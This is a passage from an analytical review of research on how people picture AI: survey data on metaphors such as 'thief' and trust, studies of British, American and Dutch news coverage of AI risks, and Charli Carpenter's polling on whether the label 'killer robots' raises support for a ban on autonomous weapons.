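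Demographics, survey date and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness. Adding the metaphor groups and the three scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. The researchers correctly describe this as 75% and 80% more variation explained, but the gains are nine and eight percentage points, and about four fifths of the variation remains unexplained.

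| Factor | Difference in trust (1 to 5) | Difference in willingness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Called AI a thief | −0.60 | −0.69 |
| Called AI a synthesizer | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Called AI a brain | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| Called AI a god | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Is a woman or non-binary | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| Human likeness, lowest to highest | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| Warmth, lowest to highest | +1.26 | +1.68 |
| Competence, lowest to highest | +1.23 | +1.72 |
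| Frequency of AI use, lowest to highest | +1.54 | +2.71 |

Warmth and competence look far more important than any single metaphor, partly because of how the researchers scaled them. The figure of 1.26 compares the coldest answer in the survey with the warmest, and few people's answers are that far apart. The figure for "thief" compares people who used the metaphor with otherwise similar people who didn't. That gap in trust is nearly three times the gap between men and everyone else, but only 57 of the 12,000 people used the metaphor, so it can't account for much of the overall variation in trust.

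"Tool", "assistant" and "robot" made no detectable difference to trust once the statistical model included the three scores. Without the scores, "assistant", "friend" and "teacher" predicted more trust, probably because these are warm words.

### Why the link need not be an effect

Suppose an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator, and as a result distrusts AI and calls it a thief. This person would add to the survey's correlation between the metaphor and distrust, even though neither caused the other. Controlling for age, gender and frequency of use doesn't correct for this, because the statistical model doesn't include lost work.

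Distrust could also come before the metaphor, as it could for the Argentines who disliked AI and thought of robots. In some answers the metaphor and the attitude are barely separate. A person who writes that AI is basically plagiarism has already given an opinion of it, and the trust questions record that opinion again. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the questions may also have affected the results. Participants wrote their metaphor before rating their trust, so writing "thief" may have led some of them to give lower ratings.

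The researchers say their data can't support causal conclusions, but they advise designers to choose metaphors that encourage an appropriate level of trust, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". That may well be true, but the advice works only if changing the metaphor changes people's trust. Testing this requires a survey experiment, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines the question for humanlike language.

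Frequent users in the survey trusted AI more, but after the survey ended, AI use and concern about its harms both rose. This is a reason not to treat such correlations as forecasts. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics that interested them, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

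### AI as a thief

The "thief" metaphor is rare, but it shows anchoring and objectification more clearly than the common metaphors do. Companies train AI models on huge numbers of texts and pictures, many of them copyrighted, and few people have a ready category for this. Someone who calls it stealing anchors it in crime, a category that includes an owner, a loss and a wrongdoer. Wagner and colleagues give a similar example from the early years of AIDS, which people first understood through syphilis or, if they were religious, as God's punishment. Objectification then turns the wrongdoer into a concrete image. One participant called AI a grave robber, and another compared it to someone who traces a picture, changes the colours and takes all the credit.

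Describing AI as a thief suggests the usual remedies for theft, that the taker should have asked and should now pay. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of AI metaphors, examines why such comparisons matter for policy. Campaigners use the theft metaphor deliberately. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reported that the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, launched a protest called "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026. Local 802 AFM, a musicians' union, lists the demands as licences, payment and a right to opt out of training.

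Survey participants mostly accused AI itself of stealing, while the campaign accuses the companies that build it. A court can order a company to pay but not a program, so the thief metaphor leads to compensation only if people also see a company as responsible for the AI.

Participants also disagreed about what AI steals. Some meant writing and art, but others wrote "job stealing" or "taking people's jobs". A licence fee could compensate writers and artists, but it wouldn't help a warehouse worker whose employer buys a robot. Cheng and colleagues connect the metaphor with public concern about copyright, but three of the five further examples they print in an appendix are about jobs. They don't report how many of the 57 people meant each kind of theft. They find no significant difference by gender, ethnicity or age in who used the metaphor. Occupation would be a more interesting comparison,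 because Wagner and colleagues would expect a group's images to come from its daily experience, as when French villagers likened mental illness to milk turning sour.

The study didn't measure support for consent, compensation or any other remedy. The closest question was whether participants would allow AI to use their own data, which concerns their own behaviour and not a rule for companies. Someone who would refuse might still oppose a law, and people who would agree might want everyone else to have a choice.

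Other surveys did ask about remedies. In May 2024, while the metaphor study was under way, YouGov asked 12,876 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on the open internet, noting that it contains large amounts of copyrighted data. 44% said no and 20% said yes, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. If the two samples are comparable, at most about one in ninety of those who said no would have called AI a thief when asked for a metaphor, though many might have agreed that it steals if someone had suggested it.

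Support also depends on the remedy. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans thought AI programs that generate content should credit their sources, a remedy that fits plagiarism better than burglary. In a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, 87% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted companies to get permission from writers and artists before training for-profit models on their work, according to Mediaite's *Poll*. In the YouGov poll, only 48% of Republicans opposed training on the open internet, but requiring permission is a milder rule than a ban, and the campaign had an interest in the result. None of these polls included a question about what people compare AI to, so they can't show whether people who see AI as a thief are more supportive of requiring consent or payment than people who see it as a calculator.

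## Robots, algorithms and chatbots in the news

None of the twenty groups of American metaphors for AI was about weapons, although newspapers had been running stories about killer robots for years. Counting those stories can test the popular claim that the press is full of them.

### Two worlds in the British and American press

In *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) mapped the criticism of AI in 47 American and British newspapers between 2015 and 2019. They searched for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "algorithm", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "neural network", and excluded articles about Air India, Amnesty International and the artist Ai Weiwei. This left 29,342 articles, and the yearly number rose by 163% over the period.

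To find the critical articles, the two researchers labelled about 2,000 headlines by hand and trained a program on them. A headline counted as critical only if it was explicitly negative about an algorithm, robot or other computing system, so "Robots put jobs at risk" counted but "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. The program picked out 2,091 articles, or 7.1% of the total. That share stayed fairly steady, so criticism grew at roughly the same rate as overall coverage.

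Under this rule, an article with a neutral headline did not count even if half of it was about dangers. Crépel and Cardon don't claim that their collection is representative, because they were more interested in the variety of the criticism than in its volume.

They then used software to map which terms appeared together in the same sentences of the critical articles. The map had 23 clusters, and five of them held three quarters of the articles. The largest was about web algorithms such as Facebook's news feed (22%), followed by the future of AI, including human extinction (18%), job automation (14%), killer robots (11%) and facial recognition (10%).

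Crépel and Cardon divided their map of news articles into a "robots" half, which covers machines that act on their own and has 53% of the articles, and an "algorithms" half, which covers software built into everyday services and has 47%. They placed the dividing line so that the halves would be similar in size, so the near-equal split doesn't show which kind of story the press prefers. They found that articles in the two halves describe who is harming whom in different ways.

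| | Robots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Culprits | weapons, drones, cars and other machines, with few companies named | parts of online services, with Facebook, Google and Amazon named most |
| Victims | "humans" and "humankind", less often workers, drivers or soldiers | users, children, women, black people, gay people |
| Harms | extinction, war, domination, replacement | discrimination, surveillance, censorship, misinformation |
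| Time | the next 30, 50 or 100 years | this week, recent months |
| People and institutions | Elon Musk, the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch | Mark Zuckerberg, Donald Trump, the US Senate, civil liberties groups |
| Remedies | a ban, a petition, human oversight | lawsuits, government regulation |

The robot stories anchor AI in the category of rivals or enemies, while the algorithm stories anchor it in the category of products, which have makers. When the *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that a medical algorithm favoured white patients over sicker black ones, readers could see who had lost out and could ask who had built and bought the software. A year earlier, the same newspaper had warned that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we would never escape". It is much harder to identify who would be legally responsible for that outcome.

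Crépel and Cardon call the robot stories prophecy and the algorithm stories critique. They argue that prophecy takes a global threat out of politics by placing it in an indefinite future, where nobody in particular is responsible for it. Critique involves naming opponents and suggesting ways to restrain them.

This describes articles about extinction well, but it fits killer robots badly. The typical terms of the robot half include "ban", "petition", "human oversight" and Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a treaty on such weapons. A *Daily Star* headline from August 2017 reads "Top scientists call for ban on killer robots to prevent apocalyptic war". Its tone is prophetic, but it still names a measure and the people asking for it. Stories about job automation also have identifiable victims and employers. The robot half groups these subjects with extinction because the articles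 share a vocabulary, which doesn't mean they share the same politics.

Crépel and Cardon also find traces of the robot in stories about algorithms. Journalists often call biased software a black box that not even its makers control, which makes a company's product seem somewhat independent, like a robot.

Robots returned to the news in these years, although the technology behind the coverage was new. From about 2013, researchers made rapid progress with deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. Deep learning has little in common with the earlier AI research that inspired stories about reasoning machines, but journalists already knew those stories and used them. The English abstract, *Robots vs algorithms*, treats a 2015 open letter as a milestone in their revival. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky signed the letter, which warned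 of risks to humanity's existence. Crépel and Cardon also accept an argument by Madeleine Clare Elish and danah boyd that the prophecy helps to sell ordinary predictive software by making it look like a step towards artificial life. Science fiction may therefore have helped attract investment to companies that blame it for the public's distrust.

### More warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news websites in English, eight American, five British and five Indian. Coverage rose from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although they report a tenfold increase in the abstract.

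The researchers wanted to know what role AI played in a sentence, which a word count can't show. They used semantic frames, a tool from linguistics. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles, and is narrower than the framing of an issue. The "warning" frame, for instance, has a speaker and a topic. In a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the use of such images is the topic. A program trained on a large hand-annotated dictionary of frames labelled 420,155 frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers could then distinguish a sentence in which scientists warn about AI from one in which an AI system warns a driver.

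Ryazanov and colleagues selected 19 frames connected with danger, which together rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames. The paper's appendix gives the counts for each frame, which can be converted to rates to see which frames account for the increase.

| Frame | Per 10,000 frames, before | Per 10,000 frames, after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 | yes |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 | yes |
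| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 | yes |
| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 | no |
| Weapon | 11.2 | 11.4 | no |
| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 | no |
| Military | 5.7 | 4.0 | no |

The first three frames account for the whole net rise. Journalists wrote more about risk and quoted more people giving warnings, but weapons took up almost exactly the same share of the language as before. Because coverage grew so much, the number of weapon frames still rose from 55 to 425, so a general news reader would have come across more of them.

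Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences containing a danger frame, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35% by one researcher's count and 31% by the other's). In the rest it was neutral or was helping against another danger. In the later sentences it was the source about two thirds of the time (64% and 67.5%). Part of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, and part came from vague threats, which rose from 13% to 28% by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. A reader who learns only that AI is "risky" has to imagine the danger, and is likely to use an image they already have.

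These comparisons may well exaggerate the change, because the mix of websites shifted. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and the Indian sites had barely covered AI before ChatGPT. Some of the increase in alarm may come from outlets that cover most topics with alarm. The researchers also report that the share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times in the later period, up from 8.8, so it had more chances to contain a danger frame. The table avoids this problem by using the share of all frames.

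The statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers signed came out on 30 May 2023, a day before the collection ended, so it can explain very little of the rise. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most things people can, made up about 1.9% of the total in both periods.

### When AI speaks in the news

Ryazanov and colleagues found that journalists wrote about AI as a person less often after ChatGPT's release, even though chatbots answer in the first person. The share of sentences in which AI had the role of someone who thinks, knows or speaks fell from 3.2% to 2.3%.

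One cliché accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the share of humanlike sentences. In the summer of 2022, companies released several popular image generators, and websites published many articles about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 60. This formula made up more than a fifth of the humanlike sentences in the earlier period and well under a tenth in the later one. The number of humanlike sentences still rose, from 190 to 1,011.

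The kind of humanlike language also changed, with phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" becoming more common. The most common roles journalists gave ChatGPT mostly involved communication, while they more often described AI in general as a tool, a product or a topic of research. Americans' metaphors for AI shifted in the same direction over the following months, though people could have picked that up from chatbots as easily as from the news.

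The two readers agreed on only 65% of the earlier humanlike sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The reader with a computer science background tended to see established technical terms, such as "machine learning", while the other, a social scientist, more often saw a machine with human abilities. If two people on the same project differ this much, newspaper readers presumably do too.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, examined a larger body of text over a longer period, using software to find topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed AI professionals about these topics, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They describe three debates about AI. The first is about whether people make it by designing it from the top down or by letting abilities emerge from ever larger amounts of computing, the second is about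 whether it is a passive tool or a humanlike mind, and the third is mainly about whether to slow its development or speed it up. Separating these debates is useful because someone can think of AI as a mind and also want to develop it faster. However, the interviewees work with AI and may understand it quite differently from people who only read about it.

### Which risks get the most coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, ranked the types of risk in English-language news from 27 countries. They started with 42,853 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o identified the articles that reported an effect of AI, summarised the negative effects and sorted the summaries into types. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles, or 38%. The shares below are percentages of those articles, and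 one article can count under several types.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | the end of humanity, loss of control leading to war | 7.2% |
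| Environmental | use of energy and water | 1.9% |

Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential harms did. The ranking was similar in all six world regions, with societal risks always first and legal risks second.

The ranking covers only six of the twelve types that Allaham and colleagues began with. They kept those that GPT-4o could recognise reasonably well when compared with human coders. They dropped the concentration of power, so the study can't show where it would have ranked. For some of the six, more than a third of GPT-4o's choices differed from the coders', although the researchers found most of the mismatches defensible. Environmental risk ranked last, but this may be out of date because the articles end before many of the disputes over data centres.

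*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, analysed a similar collection of 12,385 articles from six countries using seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. None of the seven is specific to existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots with easily broken safeguards and appears in 20% of the American articles. A campaigner could therefore cite this 20%, and a sceptic the 7% from the researchers' other analysis.

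The American articles also show that a single category can cover very different stories. Stories about safety failures tended to concern systems that didn't work well enough in left-leaning outlets, and systems so capable that they might wipe out humanity in right-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination and toxic content more often than left-leaning ones (36% of their articles against 25%), but they described different victims. They reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured left-wing views. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

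Both sets of stories belong to Crépel and Cardon's world of algorithms, and both have a culprit, a victim and a complaint of injustice. Their readers could easily agree that algorithms discriminate but want opposite rules.

### Did coverage alarm the Dutch?

All of these studies measure what journalists wrote. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) also followed the audience in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, so theirs is the most direct test of whether coverage affects public alarm.

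A moral panic is a burst of hostile public discussion that treats something as a much greater threat than it is. Since the 1970s, sociologists have usually said that the news media play a leading role in starting moral panics, but few have compared what the media reported with what the audience came to think. Dubèl and colleagues expected ChatGPT to set off a panic in the Netherlands. Under the theory they were testing, coverage would grow and become more negative, and the public would become more negative too, especially the people who saw the most negative coverage.

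The news sample consisted of 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 17 Dutch print and online outlets published between January and October 2023. Software translated every sentence containing "ChatGPT" into English and labelled its attitude to ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. An article's score, from −1 to 1, was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. The labels matched those of a human coder fairly well.

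To study audiences, they surveyed the same Dutch adults repeatedly and asked about ChatGPT in four rounds between January and October 2023. After checks for careless answers, the first of these rounds had 1,212 respondents and the last had 750. People who had heard of ChatGPT rated from 1 to 7 how large its effect on society would be, and whether it would make society worse or better.

The researchers linked the two sides by estimating how much coverage of each kind a person had probably seen in the four weeks before each round:

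exposure to tone = sum over all outlets of (days per week the person uses the outlet × number of articles × average score)

Suppose someone reads one newspaper five days a week and another two days a week. The first ran ten articles about ChatGPT with an average score of −0.2, and the second ran four with an average of 0.1. This person's exposure is 5 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 4 × 0.1, or −9.2. The statistical model also included the person's answer from the previous round, so it tested whether exposure predicted a change in that answer.

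News of ChatGPT spread quickly. By January or February 2023, 56% of participants had heard of it. Among those who hadn't, 38% had by the next round, followed by 39% and 28% of those still unaware in the two rounds after that. If the people who dropped out were like those who stayed, nearly nine in ten had heard of it by the autumn. Press coverage seems to have helped. With other characteristics held at their average, the model predicted that 54% of people with high exposure to the coverage would learn of ChatGPT between rounds, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

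Nothing else went as the theory predicted. Coverage rose at first and then declined. Its overall tone didn't change, though the share of negative sentences fell a little and the share of neutral ones grew. Over the year, participants came to expect ChatGPT to have a slightly smaller and slightly more positive effect on society. The tone of the coverage they had seen made no detectable difference to whether they expected ChatGPT to improve society. Coverage that was strongly for or against ChatGPT, or that described it in powerful words, made no detectable difference to how large an effect they expected.

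A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too weak to find one. For strongly opinionated coverage, the estimate was zero with a standard error of 0.02, in units of the normal spread of people's answers. A large effect of exposure, as the researchers measured it, is therefore unlikely. But their measure was rough, because it relied on people's own reports of how often they read each outlet, taken from the first round of the survey, and assumed that a regular reader sees everything. Errors of this kind tend to push estimates towards zero.

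The comparison also works only if outlets covered ChatGPT differently. If every Dutch newspaper took much the same view of it, that view could have influenced all readers equally, and comparing readers would miss the effect. People who didn't read newspapers could also have heard the same things from a colleague who did.

The biggest limitation is that the Dutch press stayed calm, so Dubèl and colleagues could not observe how a wave of frightening coverage affects readers. They also analysed only sentences that named ChatGPT, so an article about autonomous weapons or extinction counted only where it mentioned the chatbot. The ratings were about society in general, and none concerned a rule or a ban. The study is good evidence against the idea that any new technology sets off a press panic that spreads to the public, but it does not test how people respond to coverage of killer robots.

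### Is the press full of killer robots?

By the available counts, killer robots and existential risk make up a small share of news coverage of AI. Crépel and Cardon found about 230 articles on killer robots in five years, or roughly one per newspaper per year. These were 11% of the critical articles and 0.8% of all the articles they collected. Adding the whole cluster on the future of AI, which includes stories of extinction, brings the share of all articles to about 2%. In the 27-country study, articles on existential risk were 7.2% of those reporting a negative effect, but under 3% of all articles.

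These figures are probably too low. Crépel and Cardon's program classified articles by their headlines, and their search could miss a report on autonomous weapons that used none of their terms for AI. Even if the true number were three times as high, stories about killer robots would still be a small part of AI news.

Earlier research had similar findings. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed it and report that most studies found coverage positive overall, with the positive stories usually about business, health care and education. Crépel and Cardon cite a 2018 study by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, who found that British coverage was mostly about technical advances and their commercial uses. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of the *New York Times* and found that the discussion had become more optimistic since 2010. They also found growing concern about losing control of AI,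 which can appear in a minority of articles even when coverage is positive on average.

That minority of articles may still have more influence than its size suggests. A few photographs were enough to make Dolly the sheep a familiar image of cloning, and one memorable story a year might be enough to remind readers of the killer robots most of them already know from films. Counting articles can't show whether this happens, but it does rule out the simpler explanation that people think of killer robots because most newspaper coverage of AI is about them.

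The disagreement over how negative the press is comes largely from what researchers decided to count.

| Study | Outlets and dates | What counted as negative | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crépel and Cardon | 47 American and British newspapers, 2015–2019 | a critical headline | 7% |
| Allaham and colleagues | news sites in 27 countries, 2022–2024 | a negative effect anywhere in the article | 38% |
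| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news websites, 2022–2023 | a danger frame in any sentence mentioning AI | 38% before ChatGPT, 45% after |

A headline has room for one idea, whereas a thousand-word article will often qualify it. The danger frames also include sentences in which AI is helping to prevent the danger. The table therefore does not show that the press became five times as negative between 2019 and 2022.

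The choice of outlets also matters. Several of the largest earlier studies relied mainly on the *New York Times*. Ryazanov and colleagues used outlets such as the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* instead, because they wanted free sites with mass audiences and couldn't collect paywalled articles. For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues obtained the text of only about a quarter of the articles they selected, mostly because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing pages. Both samples are closer to what people read for free than to what subscribers read.

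The years a study covers can change which AI risks it finds the press worried about, even when the method stays the same. In Crépel and Cardon's collection, coverage of killer robots and job automation peaked in 2017 and 2018. By 2019 journalists were writing less about both and much more about facial recognition and deepfakes.

Search terms have the strongest effect, because they determine which articles a study includes. Crépel and Cardon included "algorithm" in their search and found that the biggest group of critical articles was about Facebook, YouTube and Google. Ryazanov and colleagues kept only sentences that mentioned AI or ChatGPT, so they would usually have missed a story about Facebook's algorithm. The two studies therefore don't show that journalists stopped worrying about algorithms. For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues took nine of their 40 search terms from a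 database of AI failures, which probably skewed the collection slightly towards stories about things going wrong.

Narrowing the subject can have a similar effect. According to Bar-Ilan University, researchers who read coverage of ChatGPT from around the world found a mixture of wonder and worry about health care and education, but an apocalyptic tone about politics. One example is a warning from NPR, the American public radio network, that ChatGPT can confidently make things up. The warning is true and useful, but not apocalyptic. Someone who reads closely for fear may find it in sentences that a program would label neutral.

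All of these counts come from programs that analyze only text, so an article about a chip maker's rising profits would count as good economic news even if the editor had put a picture of the Terminator's skull at the top.

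## Whether the name "killer robots" raises support for a ban

Editors illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with film robots. When governments met at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss these weapons, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a still from *RoboCop* under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*. The main coalition calling for a ban is named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Opponents of a ban say such names and pictures scare people into supporting a treaty. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, began testing that claim a month after the campaign started.

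### Where the name came from

Journalists were using the image before the campaign existed. Carpenter's history of the dispute, *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), traces references to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in reports on military robots back to 2007. Most of the people raising the alarm in those years were scientists. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for autonomous robots to tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. Sharkey and others formed a committee on robot arms control and asked disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they worried that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up fears from Hollywood films.

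By April 2013 enough organisations had been persuaded to launch the campaign, led by Human Rights Watch. They adopted the journalists' phrase "killer robots" partly to address its science-fiction associations early. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, argued that everyone was thinking of science fiction anyway, so it was best to mention it and then move on to real weapons. The coalition chose a friendly robot called David Wreckham as its mascot and said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator. With diplomats and military lawyers, campaigners used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Such control requires a person who understands what the weapon is doing, can intervene and is accountable for the result.

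Gregory McNeal of *Forbes* accused the campaign of scaremongering, and Ronald Arkin, a professor who supports the weapons, told the 2014 meeting that the coalition's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". According to Carpenter's history, though, no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator in the debate itself. Only supporters of the weapons did, to dismiss the coalition's arguments.

Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, used interviews with leading campaigners and observation at their events to explore how science fiction affects real politics. Science fiction seems to have hindered the campaigners when organisations turned the scientists away and when opponents used it for ridicule, but to have helped them by supplying a name that they said ordinary people would understand. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter describes jokes about films as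 a way to ease arguments between people who disagree about serious matters.

Much of this account comes from campaigners, who have an interest in seeming reluctant to sensationalise, and Carpenter attended the 2014 meeting as a consultant to Article 36, an organisation in the coalition. But the early refusals reflect poorly on the organisations, which are therefore unlikely to have invented them. The refusals also show how an image can affect policy without changing any voter's mind, because the organisations acted on what they expected the public to think years before anyone asked the public.

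### Two questions with two wordings each

In May 2013 Carpenter placed two questions in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* gives the full wording. In the first question, respondents read that humans pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". Carpenter then asked how they felt about using these in war, calling them "robotic weapons" for half the sample and "lethal robots" for the other half.

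The second question described a campaign by citizen groups for a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life". Half the sample read that this was "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", and the other half read that it was "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

| Answer | Using the weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
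| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

In total, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign. Carpenter found almost no difference between the wordings on either question.

The first question was a mild test of the name, because neither version used the words "killer robots" and both contained some form of "robot". The second question used the campaign's name in one version, but that version left out the word "ban". If "killer robots" attracts some people and "ban" attracts others, the two changes could cancel out. All respondents had also just read an explanation of the weapons, and all read what the treaty would require. The survey therefore tested whether a name raises support among people who already know what it refers to, not among people who see only a headline or a placard and have much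 less information.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their opinions. As she reported in Good Authority, very few opponents of the weapons mentioned a robot uprising. Three of their four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One person wrote that "killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack". Others worried about hackers, malfunctions or a future tyrant who might turn the weapons on Americans, and some found the idea creepy. Supporters of the weapons mostly wanted to keep American troops out of danger, although serving and former troops in the sample opposed the weapons even more than civilians did.

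These answers suggest that few people had the Terminator in mind, but they do contain the image of a human soldier. Someone who complains that a machine has no conscience or empathy is comparing it with a soldier, who is supposed to have both. Few people would make that complaint about a landmine. In Moscovici's terms, these respondents anchored the weapon in the category of soldiers and judged it an unfit one. The survey's description of weapons that make decisions independently made this comparison easier. Respondents also repeatedly insisted that a human must remain "in the loop", a phrase they had just read in the question.

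People don't always know where their opinions come from. Someone who has distrusted armed machines since seeing *The Terminator* as a child may sincerely give a moral reason for it as an adult. Carpenter's list of reasons shows which arguments people find worth giving, and it is good evidence that most opponents would not defend their view by pointing to a film.

### Labels, question order and films

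Kevin Young and Carpenter examined the role of films more closely in a 2018 article for *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised in Good Authority. They made three comparisons using a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

The first comparison was between people who read about "autonomous weapons" and people who read about "killer robots". For the second, everyone saw a list of popular films and television series, several featuring killer robots, and said which they had seen. Half the sample did this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. If a reminder of film robots frightens people, those who saw the list first should have been more opposed to the weapons. The third comparison was between people who had seen many of the science-fiction titles and people who had seen few.

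Neither the label nor the order made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the link was stronger among those who saw the list first, but it appeared only among the heaviest viewers. Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, and that Americans oppose the weapons because of legitimate fears about them.

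Public opinion on autonomous weapons can change. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support in four countries. Fixed opinions among Americans are therefore not enough to explain why the survey did not detect an effect from the label "killer robots". The label may have had an effect too small for the survey to detect.

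The 2013 survey had a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points for the full sample. Halving the number of people multiplies the margin by √2, and comparing two halves multiplies it by √2 again:

margin for a difference between the two wordings = 3.6 × √2 × √2 = 7.2 points

If the name "killer robots" raised support for the campaign by five percentage points, a survey of this size would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The effect would have to be about ten points for that chance to reach four in five. An analysis that uses all the grades of support and opposition can do somewhat better, but it could still miss an effect large enough to matter to campaigners.

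The result is strong enough to reject the claim that the label created most of the opposition. Even if the label had added seven points, about 51% of the people who read the neutral wording would still have opposed the weapons, compared with 58% of those who read "killer robots".

Young and Carpenter's 2018 article probably reanalysed answers from the May 2013 survey. Carpenter's 2014 history mentions that the survey also asked about films, with half the sample seeing those questions first, and its sample size and design match those in the 2018 article. If so, the 2018 finding on the label confirms that the first result holds under better statistical analysis, but it doesn't show that a new sample would give the same result.

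It also makes the finding about science-fiction fans less secure. In 2014 Carpenter reported that neither film viewing nor question order had a significant effect, and that people who had never seen *The Terminator* were as opposed as those who had. She and Young found the effect later, when they looked at how much science fiction people had seen. That may well be the better measure, but trying several measures raises the chance of finding an effect by luck. The group of heaviest viewers was also small. If it was a fifth of the sample, the margin of error for comparing the two question orders within it would be about 16 points. Only a very large difference could reach significance in a group that small, and such differences tend to shrink when someone repeats the study.

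### Fans choose their films

Even if the link is real, the films may not have caused it. The respondents chose what to watch, and someone who enjoys stories about robots may have thought about armed machines for years, read about real ones and come to oppose them for reasons that have little to do with the films. In Carpenter's survey, opposition was related to age, education and interest in public affairs, all of which could also affect what people watch. Young and Carpenter could adjust for the characteristics they had measured, but probably not for an interest in thinking about machines.

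The effect of question order is harder to dismiss, because respondents were randomly assigned to see the list of films first or later. Fans in both halves had chosen what they watched, so those choices can't explain why the link was stronger in one half. If that difference holds up, being reminded of the films made fans more opposed. This is the best evidence in the study that the image can change an opinion, though it covers only a minority of Americans, who had seen many films with robots.

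Assigning the film is the cleaner method. Appel, a psychologist at the University of Koblenz-Landau, and his co-authors had some participants watch a film with a humanlike robot in a main role and others watch a different film. Those who saw the robot came away with a clearer understanding of such machines, and people who understood them more clearly tended to associate them more closely with themselves. The experiment did not involve weapons, but it suggests that a film can give people a picture of a robot without making them want to keep their distance from it.

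Films about killer robots don't all teach the same lesson. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, points out that American stories about robots and killing vary a good deal and aren't always about an uprising. In *Terminator 2*, a robot like the assassin in the first film protects a boy. Someone who has seen both films could use either to argue for or against armed machines, so the number of films a person has seen is a rough guide to what they learned from them.

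The label may also have been too familiar to add anything. By 2013 journalists had been referring to the Terminator in reports on military robots for six years, so people who read the neutral wording may have pictured it too. People who had never seen *The Terminator* were no less opposed, which is some evidence against this explanation, but people can know what the robot looks like without having seen the film.

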